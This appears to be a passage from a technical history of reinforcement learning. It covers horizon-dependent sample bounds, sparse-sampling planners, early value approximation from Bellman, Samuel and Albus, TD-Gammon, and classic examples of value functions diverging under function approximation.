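The cube suggests that long tasks are much harder than short ones. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether this is real or an effect of how theorists scale rewards and count data. If each step can earn up to 1, an episode of H steps can earn up to H, so an error of ε = 1 is all of the possible reward when H = 1 but only a thousandth of it when H = 1,000. Longer episodes also yield more data. A fair comparison should therefore scale the total reward of an episode to at most 1 and count episodes instead of steps.

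There are two ways to scale the rewards. One caps the reward at 1/H per step. The other caps only the total, so a single step may earn all of it, as in the combination lock. The second assumption is weaker and makes the learner's problem harder. The natural benchmark is a *contextual bandit*, a one-step task in which the agent sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward. Learning one takes on the order of SA/ε² episodes. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that under the second assumption a task of H steps needs at least H times as many.

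Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, refuted the conjecture with an algorithm whose number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of H. They first build a finite list of policies that contains a near-optimal one for every possible MDP. The list is enormous, but the data needed to evaluate all its policies grows only with the logarithm of its length, because transitions recorded under one policy can be reused to simulate another. When the simulated policy selects action a in state s, the simulation takes the next unused sample for that pair. Evaluating the whole list takes exponential time, so the algorithm is useful for the proof but impractical to run.

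A few months later, Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, achieved the same dependence on H with an efficient algorithm. Like earlier methods, it uses optimistic bonuses, but it sizes them by the estimated variance of the next state's value. It needs on the order of SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, up to logarithms, where the first term is the bandit benchmark.

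Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, later removed even the logarithm of H, with an optimal leading term. This is difficult because the best value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so there are H value functions to learn. But with non-negative rewards, each state's value can only fall as fewer steps remain. If values are rounded to multiples of 0.1, the value of one state can therefore change at most ten times, and the values of 21 states can form at most 211 different tables, even if the episode lasts a billion steps. Simple rounding is too crude, because it can create variance where there was almost none, and much of the paper is about a gentler version.

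The table below evaluates these bounds at S = 21, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. It includes EULER, an efficient algorithm that Zanette and Brunskill published in 2019. The bandit benchmark is 8,400 episodes.

| Result | Order of the number of episodes | H = 1,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EULER | SA/ε² + (S²A + S^(3/2) A H^(3/2))/ε | 120 million | 3.8 trillion |
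| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Zhang and colleagues | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 24 trillion | 24 trillion |

Of the four bounds, only the 2026 one both avoids H, even inside a logarithm, and matches the benchmark in its first term. For this small table, however, that term dominates only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. At ordinary accuracies the 2020 bound is far better, and its logarithm of H matters little.

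The simulator bound agrees with this when expressed in the same units. At γ = 0.99, an error of a fraction x of the largest possible value is ε = 100x, so each entry needs 100³/(100x)² = 100/x² samples. An episode of 100 steps provides 100 samples, so the whole table takes about SA/x² episodes. Two of the bound's three powers of the horizon came from the scale of the rewards, and the third came from counting steps instead of episodes.

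These results assume that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. If they can differ at every step, the learner has to estimate H separate models, which makes an extra factor of H unavoidable. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, without a simulator, the optimal number of episodes is on the order of SAH³/ε² when each step can earn up to 1. Rescaling the total reward to at most 1 removes only two of the three factors of H. The results also apply to the best available algorithm, and an agent that explores the lock at random still needs 2^H attempts.

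### Planning without a table

Every bound so far includes the number of states, S. An algorithm that must output a complete policy can't avoid some dependence on S, because writing the policy down takes S entries. But an agent only needs an action for the state it is in, and Kearns and colleagues used this to make the computation needed for planning independent of S.

Their *sparse sampling* algorithm builds a tree from the current state. For each of the k actions, it draws C random next states from the simulator, then does the same from each of those states, down to depth H. It assigns the value 0 to the states at the bottom. Working back up, it estimates each action's value as the reward plus γ times the average value of the C sampled next states, and takes the largest estimate at each state as that state's value. At the current state, it picks the action with the highest estimate. After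 the agent moves, the algorithm discards the tree and builds a new one.

The algorithm uses the C samples only to estimate the average value of the next states, and as with Rust's random points, the error of that estimate does not depend on the size of the state space. The samples can therefore be enough even when there are billions of possible next states and the tree misses nearly all of them. All the averages in the tree have to be accurate at the same time, which raises the required C, but only by a factor that is polynomial in the depth.

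Sparse sampling takes on the order of (kC)^H operations per decision, which grows exponentially with the horizon H. Even a modest tree with four actions, ten samples per action and a depth of eight has 40⁸, or about 6.6 trillion, states at the bottom. The version with a performance guarantee is far too large to run. With γ = 0.9, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give H = 79 and C ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰, or about 10⁸⁹⁷ operations per decision. By Zurek and Chen's bound, learning the arm's entire ten-bin table at the same γ and accuracy would take fewer than 10²³ samples. Sparse sampling avoids exponential growth in the number of variables, but on these numbers its exponential growth in the horizon is worse. The tree grows in the same way as the number of histories under hidden state, even though the agent here sees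 every state.

A planner that has only a simulator cannot avoid making exponentially many queries in some problems. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth H in which one randomly chosen leaf carries a reward. Nothing indicates where that leaf is, so a planner must make on the order of 2^H queries. The tree resembles the combination lock in having two actions per state and one rewarding sequence. In the lock, however, every wrong action leads back to the same known state, so 20 steps involve 20 states and a careful explorer needs 230 moves. In the tree, every action leads to a new state, so 20 steps involve about two million states and optimistic exploration doesn't help. A long horizon requires this many queries only if states do not recur. Kearns and colleagues note that their planner can merge identical states at the same depth, which keeps its search tree no wider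 than the number of reachable states.

Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) makes the branches share next states. Its planner draws one set of next states for each time step and evaluates every candidate action against that set, giving more weight to the states that the action is more likely to reach. With 1,000 states per step, four actions and 20 steps, this takes 80 million weighted terms, whereas a tree with just ten samples per action would have about 10³² leaves. In three continuous-control benchmarks, the method matched or beat tree-based planners, often in less time.

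Their proof that the computation is polynomial in the horizon requires the shared states to overlap enough with the states each action leads to. Rust's algorithm has the same needle-in-the-haystack problem, and the binary tree, where no two actions lead to the same state, violates the requirement completely. The new planner has one advantage over Rust's algorithm, which fixes its points in advance: it can choose where to sample at each step based on the states and actions it is evaluating. How much overlap remains in a problem with many variables depends on the problem.

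Most planners have kept the tree but made it smaller. Monte Carlo tree search expands the most promising branches first. RL Theory's *online planning* traces this family of methods back to sparse sampling. Kearns and colleagues also suggest making the tree shallower by putting an estimated value at the bottom instead of 0. Each level above multiplies an error at the bottom by γ. With γ = 0.9, estimates that are within 1 of the truth instead of within 10 make 22 of the 79 levels unnecessary. But the planner needs these estimates for states it has never visited, and a table has no useful estimates for those states.

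## Features and small networks in place of the table, up to 1995

Researchers used formulas to estimate the values of unvisited states as early as the 1950s. These early formulas differ mainly in which states share a parameter, which determines how far a correction at one state spreads to others.

### Coefficients instead of grid points

Bellman and Dreyfus stored a value function as the coefficients of a polynomial. For a single state variable c between −1 and 1, they wrote

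V(c) ≈ a₀P₀(c) + a₁P₁(c) + … + a_R·P_R(c)

where Pₖ is the Legendre polynomial of degree k. This family of polynomials is convenient because each coefficient aₖ comes from its own integral, that of V times Pₖ. One sweep of dynamic programming then has three steps:

1. The planner takes a few fixed points, placed so that a weighted sum over them gives these integrals exactly whenever V is a polynomial of low enough degree.
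2. At each point it applies the Bellman equation, using the old coefficients to compute the value of any next state it needs.
3. It converts the new values into new coefficients and discards the values.

They tried this on a six-step problem with one variable, using 14 points. The true values ran from 0 to 8.67, and the polynomial agreed with an ordinary grid to within 0.015. The method saves memory when there are more variables. Their count stopped at five variables, and the table below extends it to the robot arm's twelve.

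| State variables | Grid with 100 points per variable | Coefficients, degree 5 | Coefficients, degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 21 | 66 |
| 3 | 1 million | 56 | 286 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 252 | 3,003 |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 6,188 | 646,646 |

The 6,188 coefficients would have fitted in the memory of an IBM 704, but the obvious extension of the method to twelve variables, with six points per variable, evaluates 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, points in every sweep. Computing time, rather than memory, becomes the obstacle. A polynomial of degree 5 is also very smooth, and every state shares every coefficient, so a sharp change in the true values in one region distorts the estimates everywhere else. *Polynomial approximation* (Bellman, Kalaba and Kotkin, 1962) reports tests in only one or two dimensions, where a grid was still practical.

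### A table and a formula for checkers

Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), tried a table and a formula on the same game, also on an IBM 704. His program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked back to the best move. In the first experiment, it saved the positions it met to tape, with their scores from this search. After many games, the tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that the middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions.

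In the second experiment, the score was a weighted sum of 16 features, such as mobility, which the program selected from Samuel's list of 38. The same 16 weights applied to every position. After each move, the program compared the score it had given the previous position with the score from a search starting at the new position. If the new score was higher, the old one had presumably been too low, and the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight. Samuel's program changed the weights indirectly, through running correlations, but it was using bootstrapping 30 years before Q-learning.

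The program could not change the weight of one further feature, the advantage in pieces. Samuel needed this fixed weight because the program learned only from its own scores. Without it, the program could have made its predictions perfectly consistent by relying on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

Within 28 games the program went from very poor play to what opponents called better than average. It played the middle game well, but its openings were weak and it could not win with two kings against one, the reverse of the table's strengths and weaknesses. Learning was erratic, and at least 20 features held the largest weight at some point. In early versions, the weights oscillated because the program compared a score computed with old weights to one computed with new weights. Samuel fixed this by recomputing the old score after each change.

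A weighted sum cannot represent a feature being good in one context and bad in another. Samuel added some features for combinations, but relating 27 simple features in pairs would have taken 1,404 combination features, so he could use only a few at a time. In an unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he judged the success of this kind of learning "more a triumph of brute speed than an indication of any essential merit", and recalled that it was fast but soon reached a plateau.

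### Overlapping tiles

James Albus (1975), in *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, designed a storage scheme so that corrections would spread only to similar states. He used it to store control signals for a robot's joints, but reinforcement learning researchers later used it for value functions and called it *tile coding*.

The scheme lays several coarse grids over the same space, each shifted slightly from the last. An input falls into one cell, or tile, of each grid, and the output is the sum of the weights attached to those tiles. In Albus's one-dimensional example there are four grids. Inputs 1 and 2 share three of their four tiles, inputs 1 and 3 share two, and inputs 1 and 5 share none. To raise the output for input 1 by 1, the learner adds 0.25 to each of that input's four weights. This also raises the output for input 2 by 0.75 and for input 3 by 0.5, but does not change the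 output for input 5.

Ten variables with 30 levels each give about 6 × 10¹⁴ distinguishable inputs. Albus proposed to handle them with 2,000 weights by *hashing*, which assigns each tile to one of the weights by a fixed but effectively random rule. If every input has 20 active tiles, two unrelated inputs share no weights 82% of the time and exactly one 16.5% of the time. When they share one, correcting the output for one input changes the output for the other by only about a twentieth as much, so Albus thought the accidental overlap harmless.

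This works only if the robot stays in a small part of the space. The 2,000 weights can hold at most 2,000 independent values, regardless of the hashing. Corrections also stay local, so the learner needs experience near every state where it has to perform well. Tile coding therefore reduces the memory a fine grid needs, but the number of regions to visit still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

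### One weight, two states

Albus called the useful effect of sharing weights *generalisation* and the harmful one *learning interference*. Both result from how a learner adjusts the weights.

Let each state s have features x₁(s), …, x_d(s), and let the approximate value be linear in them:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + … + w_d·x_d(s)

If the learner knew the true value U of the state, it could reduce the squared error ½(U − V(s))² by moving each weight a small step against the derivative, which is −(U − V(s)) · xᵢ(s). It doesn't know U, so it uses the bootstrapped target r + γV(s′) instead. This gives the *temporal-difference* (TD) update, which Richard Sutton introduced in its general form in 1988:

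δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α · δ · xᵢ(s)

The prediction error δ compares two successive predictions, and each weight changes in proportion to its feature's activity. If each state has its own feature that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, this becomes the tabular update, which corrects one entry.

The derivation treats the target as a fixed number, although the target also depends on the weights. The full derivative of ½δ² is −δ · (xᵢ(s) − γxᵢ(s′)), and the update leaves out the second term, so it is called a *semi-gradient* step. The term is left out because information should flow backwards in time, from the later estimate to the earlier one. A full gradient step would also move the later estimate towards the earlier one, even though the later estimate is closer to the reward. As a result of the omission, the update no longer follows the slope of a fixed error function, and in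 some settings the weights diverge.

Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, give an example with two states, A and B. In either state, the agent can aim for A or B and reaches its target with probability 0.8. The only reward is 1 for a move from B to B, so the best policy always aims for B. With γ = 0.5, the true values under that policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B. The approximator has one weight, w, and one feature, which is 2 in A and 1 in B, so V(A) = 2w and V(B) = w.

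Initially, w = 0 and α = 0.1. The agent stays in B and receives a reward of 1. The target is 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and the error is 1, so w becomes 0.1. V(B) rises from 0 to 0.1, and V(A) rises from 0 to 0.2, although the agent has never been in A. This is generalisation, because both estimates are now closer to the truth.

Suppose further stays in B have raised w to 1, so V(A) = 2 and V(B) = 1. The agent now moves from A to B for no reward. The target is 0.5 and the error is −1.5, so w changes by 0.1 × (−1.5) × 2 = −0.3. V(A) falls to 1.4, closer to its true value, but V(B) falls to 0.7, further from its true value of 1.44. This is interference, and more experience cannot end it because one weight cannot fit both states.

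The squared error, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, is smallest at w = 0.88. This gives A a value of 1.76 and B a value of 0.88, so an agent that acts on these values aims for A, the wrong state. Any negative w gives the right policy, although the values are badly wrong. Small errors in the values can therefore ruin a policy by changing the order of the states, and large errors may do no damage if they leave that order intact.

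### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro at IBM used the TD update to train a neural network to play backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) points out that deep search is also impractical, because the 21 possible dice combinations, with about 20 legal moves each, produce several hundred continuations per turn.

The network received the position as a list of numbers. Pollack and Blair (1998), who copied the design in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, report that for each of the board's 24 points, four inputs per player encoded the number of checkers there. A few more inputs covered checkers that had been hit or taken off. These roughly 196 inputs fed a layer of *hidden units*, each of which computed a weighted sum of the inputs and squashed it into the range from 0 to 1. The hidden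 units fed four outputs, which estimated the chances that White or Black would win normally or win a *gammon*, which counts double. With 40 hidden units, the network had about 8,000 weights. Unlike Samuel's features, the hidden units were learned, and the squashing allowed the value of a checker's location to depend on the rest of the board.

To choose a move, the program scored the position that each legal move led to and took the best for the side moving. It played both sides, starting from random weights. After each move it changed the weights by

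Δw = α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summing over k = 1, …, t

where Yₜ is an output for the position at time t and ∇Yₖ lists how much that output would change, at time k, if each weight changed slightly. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced Yₜ₊₁. This is again a semi-gradient step, since the derivative of the newer prediction Yₜ₊₁ does not appear. The rewards before the end are zero and γ is 1.

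The parameter λ controls how much of each error reaches earlier positions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a setting of λ = 0.7, which gives the position five moves back 17% of the correction. A nonzero λ shortens the chain of updates between an early move and the final result. However, Tesauro later found that λ = 0 worked about as well with roughly half the computation, as Strehl (2026) recounts in *PureTD*.

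Games between random players lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. But within a few thousand games, the networks learned to hit exposed checkers and protect their own. The best network given only the raw board had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. It matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which used hand-made features and learned from recorded expert games.

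Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the inputs, and these networks became TD-Gammon. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the program 80 hidden units and describes its self-play version as free of hand-made features. According to Tesauro, only the preliminary experiments did without such features, and every version that played experts had them. *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, a short online history, reports that version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games. At 60 moves per game, that is about 90 million positions, or fewer than one in a trillion of all backgammon positions.

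| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Leading players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 also added a two-step search, so more training was not the only reason for the improvement. Because backgammon involves dice, a few dozen games are too few to separate players of similar strength, and the experts' analysis of individual moves is better evidence. Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, thought its judgement of complex positions was better than his own, though he found its technique weaker in some simpler ones. For 30 years, experts had played the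 opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 with a risky move that exposed a checker. TD-Gammon chose a different move, and nearly all tournament players switched to it within a few years.

### Why it worked for backgammon

TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than many of the differences between good and bad moves. According to Tesauro, these errors cancel when the network compares moves, because the candidate positions in any one decision are very similar and its estimates for them are off by about the same amount. Shared weights help produce this cancellation, which would not occur in a table with independent errors.

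The cancellation is not reliable. Weaver and Baxter trained a simpler backgammon network by having it observe a fixed player, so the values it was learning did not change. Over one stretch of training, its average error halved while its play kept getting worse. In that run, its win rate against a benchmark program fell from 46% to 30%. In ordinary self-play, about half of their networks had such a dip, but all of them recovered.

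Tesauro also credited the dice, for three reasons. They force the program into varied positions, so it needs no deliberate exploration. They ensure that even random games end and produce a result to learn from. They make the true values smooth, because a small change in position changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas a single misplaced piece in chess can turn a win into a loss. In addition, even a linear function of the raw board plays backgammon better than a typical human beginner. The networks learned this linear part first and refined it afterwards.

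Pollack and Blair argued that the game and self-play mattered more than TD learning. They used a similar network with 20 hidden units but no TD updates. They added random noise to the current champion's weights, played the altered network against the champion, and moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards those of any challenger that won. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program by Tesauro, and their best later network won about 45%. They also found that a player's chance of winning usually stays between 15% and 85% until the two sides have passed each other, so nearly every move has consequences to learn from. Networks that trained against a fixed opponent improved less than those that played themselves, because self-play always supplies an opponent of the right strength.

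*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* took a 45% win rate against Pubeval to be about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, tested those networks against Pubeval over 10,000 games. The one with 20 hidden units won 56% and the one with 40 won 60%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and 40–45% is about as large as the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the paper's hill-climbing experiment, the weights stayed so small that the network was in effect linear, as Pubeval is. So backgammon is forgiving enough for a very crude method to find the linear part of a good strategy, but the rest of TD-Gammon's strength does seem to have come from TD learning.

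Other games lack several of these advantages. Tesauro expected a linear function of the raw board to play chess or Go very badly, because a piece's value in those games depends heavily on the pieces around it. He also expected programs for deterministic games to need artificial randomness. Early results in chess, Go and Othello were encouraging, but Pollack and Blair (1996), in *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?*, reported that there had been no comparable breakthrough in any other game or application.

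Network size and computing power were probably a large part of the problem. Strehl's backgammon program learned from self-play alone, with no expert features and no search during play, and came close to the strongest current programs. Its network has 563,000 weights, about 70 times as many as Tesauro's 40-unit network. Its training also includes a refinement phase that averages each target over all 21 dice rolls instead of sampling one. Such details evidently matter, because the developers of three other strong programs released in 2026 reported that self-play stalled well below the level they later reached by other means. Self-play can also work without dice. Strehl cites a 2026 study in which Boige and colleagues used it, without tree search, to train value networks on several deterministic board games. The results were competitive with the methods of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that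 mastered chess and Go by combining a network with search.

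## How approximate values go wrong, from 1993

No theorem explained why TD-Gammon learned so well. By 1993, other researchers had tried similar combinations of bootstrapping and neural networks on robots and other games, and many had failed, sometimes even though the network could represent a good value function. Theorists have since distinguished four causes: small errors in the values can greatly reduce reward, a maximum over noisy estimates is biased upwards, repeated updates can make the weights grow without limit, and the training data can leave out states that matter.

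### What a small error can cost

Suppose an approximator's value for every state is within ε of the true optimal value. The agent acts greedily, which means that it looks one step ahead and takes the action with the largest sum of reward and discounted estimated value. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bounded how much such an agent can lose compared with the best policy:

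1. Take the state where the agent loses most, and call this loss L. The best action there is a, but the agent picks b.
2. On the estimated values, b looks at least as good as a. The estimates can flatter b by at most γε and understate a by at most γε. Choosing b therefore costs at most 2γε, provided that the agent acts optimally from then on.
3. It does not, because it continues to act greedily. From the next state it can lose up to L again, discounted by γ.

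So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives

L ≤ 2γε / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.98. An agent that acts on an approximate Q-function with the same error can lose slightly more, up to 2ε/(1−γ) = 2.

A problem with two states, A and B, reaches the first bound exactly. B gives a reward of 0.02 at every step forever, so its true value is 2. In A the agent can stay or move to B, and neither choice gives an immediate reward, so A's true value is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. If the approximator gives both states a value of 1.99, each estimate is off by 0.01, and staying and moving look equally good. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it never earns any reward and loses 1.98. This loss is small on a scale where values can reach 100, but the agent has failed completely. Singh and Yee warn about such cases, in which a policy that never reaches the goal has almost the same discounted value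 as one that does.

The bound takes accurate estimates for granted. A planner that sweeps over the states and fits an approximator after each sweep also accumulates errors on the way. If every fit misses its targets by at most ε, these errors build up as they did in the grid world, to at most ε/(1−γ). In the example this is 1 instead of 0.01. Putting it into Singh and Yee's bound gives

2γε / (1−γ)²

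which is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the guarantee is empty.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, proved a bound of this form for a planner that groups states into cells and stores one value per cell, where ε is the largest difference between the true values of two states in the same cell. They also gave an example in which the loss equals the bound, so no proof can remove the square without further assumptions.

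Tsitsiklis and Van Roy applied their method to Tetris, which has about 10⁶¹ combinations of wall and falling piece. They grouped these by the height of the wall and the number of holes in it, which leaves a table of 4,221 entries. With their discount factor of 0.9999, a difference in value of one row between states that share an entry permits a loss of 200 million rows. A piece has four squares and a row has ten, so perfect play is worth about 4,000 discounted rows. They call the wide margin distressing, but expect that real applications rarely come close to the worst case.

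### The maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning's target contains the largest of several estimates. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is too high in three cases out of four and too low in one, so on average it is 0.5 too high, although neither estimate is biased.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a main source of the failures. If n actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by an average of

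γε · (n−1)/(n+1)

In the grid world, with four actions, γ = 0.95 and errors of up to 1, this comes to 0.57. Bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states, where the next maximum adds to it. Over a long enough path, the total would approach 0.57/(1−0.95) = 11.4, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal.

The bias does damage because it varies from state to state, and the agent needs values that rise towards the goal. Thrun and Schwartz consider a task whose only reward is 1 at the goal, so neighbouring states on the way there differ in value by a factor of γ. If γ is close to 1, this difference is tiny and the bias can reverse it. If γ is small, all values far from the goal are close to zero, so the differences between them are tiny too. With five actions and ε = 0.025, a path of 23 steps requires a γ between 0.944 and 0.964, and no γ works for 24 steps. A path of 60 steps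 requires ε below about 0.0094. These limits describe an unfavourable case, because they assume that the learner has already got the rest of the path right and that all actions in the next state look equally good.

In their robot simulation, the most successful approximator failed completely once γ reached 0.98. A less successful network often overestimated values by 10 or more, in a task where no value can exceed 1.

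The bias is smaller when one action is clearly best, which Thrun and Schwartz expect in many games. It disappears if all the actions in a state have the same error, which was nearly true in TD-Gammon because its candidate positions were very similar. A table has the same bias while its entries are noisy, but more visits average out the noise. A network of fixed size may always keep some error. Using more of the rewards that actually followed, as TD-Gammon does through λ, reduces the bias. Double DQN, a later method for deep networks, reduces it by using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value.

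### A weight that grows without limit

Both analyses treat the approximator's error as fixed in size. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's best-known example shows that this error can grow with every update. The example has two states. The first always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. There are no choices and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The approximator has a single weight w and gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w, so it is exactly right when w = 0.

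Let γ = 0.99 and start from w = 1. Both states lead to the second state, whose current value is 2, so both have the target 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The planner now looks for the new weight with the smallest sum of squared errors. The first state would fit perfectly with a weight of 1.98, and the second with 0.99. The second state's feature is twice as large, so it counts four times as much, and the best compromise is (1.98 + 4 × 0.99)/5 = 1.188. The second state's value rises to 2.376, above both of the targets the planner was trying to fit. The next sweep starts from this higher value:

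| Sweep | First state, w | Second state, 2w | Target for the next sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.188 | 2.376 | 2.352 |
| 2 | 1.411 | 2.823 | 2.794 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 30 million | 61 million | 60 million |

Each sweep multiplies w by 6γ/5, so w diverges from any nonzero starting value when γ is above 5/6. A table would converge, because the second state's entry would fall by 1% in every sweep and the first state's entry would follow it toward zero. The planner is given the transitions and finds the best fit in every sweep, so neither noise nor a lack of data causes the divergence.

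Boyan and Moore, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1995), had found similar behaviour in ordinary control tasks. In one of them, an agent crosses a square in short steps to reach a goal in one corner. The true cost of reaching the goal is linear in the two coordinates, so even a linear formula can represent it exactly. But a planner reaches this answer through a series of intermediate functions, which are flat over most of the square and fall steeply near the goal. A quadratic formula fitted to both parts gave costs that were too low in the corner furthest from the goal. The next sweep therefore favoured moves towards that corner, which lowered the costs around it further, and the final policy led away from the goal.

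The full set of results was mixed:

| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Locally weighted regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Converged by luck | Diverged | Converged | Converged by luck |
| Square with costly puddles | Not reported | Not reported | Diverged | Diverged |
| Driving a car up a steep hill | Not reported | Not reported | Converged | Diverged |

"By luck" means the intermediate functions were wrong but the final policy was optimal. The linear formula took more than 500 sweeps to reach an optimal policy. All three tasks have only two state variables, so a grid would have solved them easily.

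Leemon Baird published another counterexample in 1995. Its usual form has seven states, zero rewards and eight weights. Each of the first six states has its own weight, and its value is twice that weight plus a shared weight. The seventh state's value is its own weight plus twice the shared one. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every weight starts at 1 except the seventh state's own, which starts at 10. The first six states then have the value 3, the seventh has 12, and every target is 11.88. In one sweep, the updates for the first six states raise the shared weight by 6 × 8.88 = 53.28 times the step size, while the update for the seventh lowers it by only 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 times the step size. The seventh state's value rises, the targets rise with it, and the weights diverge, even though they can represent any set of seven values exactly.

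### Learning from the policy's own states

In the two-state example, the planner updated both states equally often. An agent that follows the transitions leaves the first state after one move and never returns, so nearly all of its updates are in the second state, where each update lowers w. With γ = 0.99, w grows only if more than about 4% of the updates are in the first state.

This observation generalises. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning with a linear approximator converges if the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. They published the full proof in 1997. It measures the difference between two value functions by its mean square, giving each state a weight equal to the long-run frequency with which the policy visits it. A TD update behaves, on average, like a small step towards the result of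 two operations:

1. The Bellman equation replaces the difference at each state by γ times the average difference at the next states. Averaging cannot increase a mean square. The next states also occur with the same long-run frequencies as the current ones, so the weights still match. The size of the difference therefore shrinks by at least a factor of γ.
2. The least-squares fit is a projection onto the functions that the approximator can represent. Like a shadow cast straight down, a projection is never longer than the original.

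Together, the two operations bring any two value functions closer, so repeating them leads to a single solution. The first step fails in the two-state example when both states have equal weight. Values of 1 and 2 have a mean square of 2.5. Both states lead to the state with value 2, so the mean square rises to 4 before discounting, and neither the discount nor the fit brings it back down to 2.5.

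The solution is not usually the best fit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that its error is at most

(1−λγ) / (1−γ)

times the smallest error any choice of weights can achieve. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 for λ = 0, 10.9 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for λ = 1, where the learner no longer bootstraps. For λ = 0, a slightly more careful version of the argument, which uses the right angle between the projection and what it leaves out, lowers the factor to 1/√(1−γ²), or about 7. Bootstrapping therefore costs some accuracy even when it is stable, although in experiments it often learns faster.

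The choice of weights also affects the policy. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy again grouped states into cells with one value each, and weighted each state by how often the resulting policy visits it. This removes one of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) from the bound on the loss when the loss is averaged with the same weights.

The convergence theorem applies to linear approximators and a fixed policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges on three states even with on-policy data, but they called it contrived and left the question open for neural networks. When the agent keeps improving its policy, the state frequencies change along with the weights. For this case, Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) that the weights of Sarsa with a linear approximator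 stay within a bounded region, though they may oscillate forever. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Gordon proved the same for the form of TD learning behind TD-Gammon, but not for its nonlinear network. In *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value-iteration and function approximation*, Fairbank and Alonso (2012) found that other algorithms can diverge with a greedy policy, even without bootstrapping.

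For a fixed policy and a linear approximator, values can diverge when approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are combined, which researchers call the *deadly triad*. A table avoids this by confining each correction to one entry. Without bootstrapping, the targets do not depend on the weights, so raising the values cannot raise the targets. With on-policy data, the agent then visits the states whose values it has raised and corrects them. A sweep that treats all states equally counts as off-policy in this sense, even though no agent generated the data. The triad does not make divergence certain, and in later tests with deep networks, values often grew too large without diverging.

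Sutton (1995) replied to Boyan and Moore in a paper with the same main title, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and reported success on all of their control tasks. He used tile coding, which keeps corrections local, and trained the agent online on the states it visited. Because he changed both at once, the results do not show how much each contributed. Giving up off-policy learning also rules out Q-learning, and an on-policy agent can't learn from old data, from another agent's experience or about several policies at once.

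### States that the data leaves out

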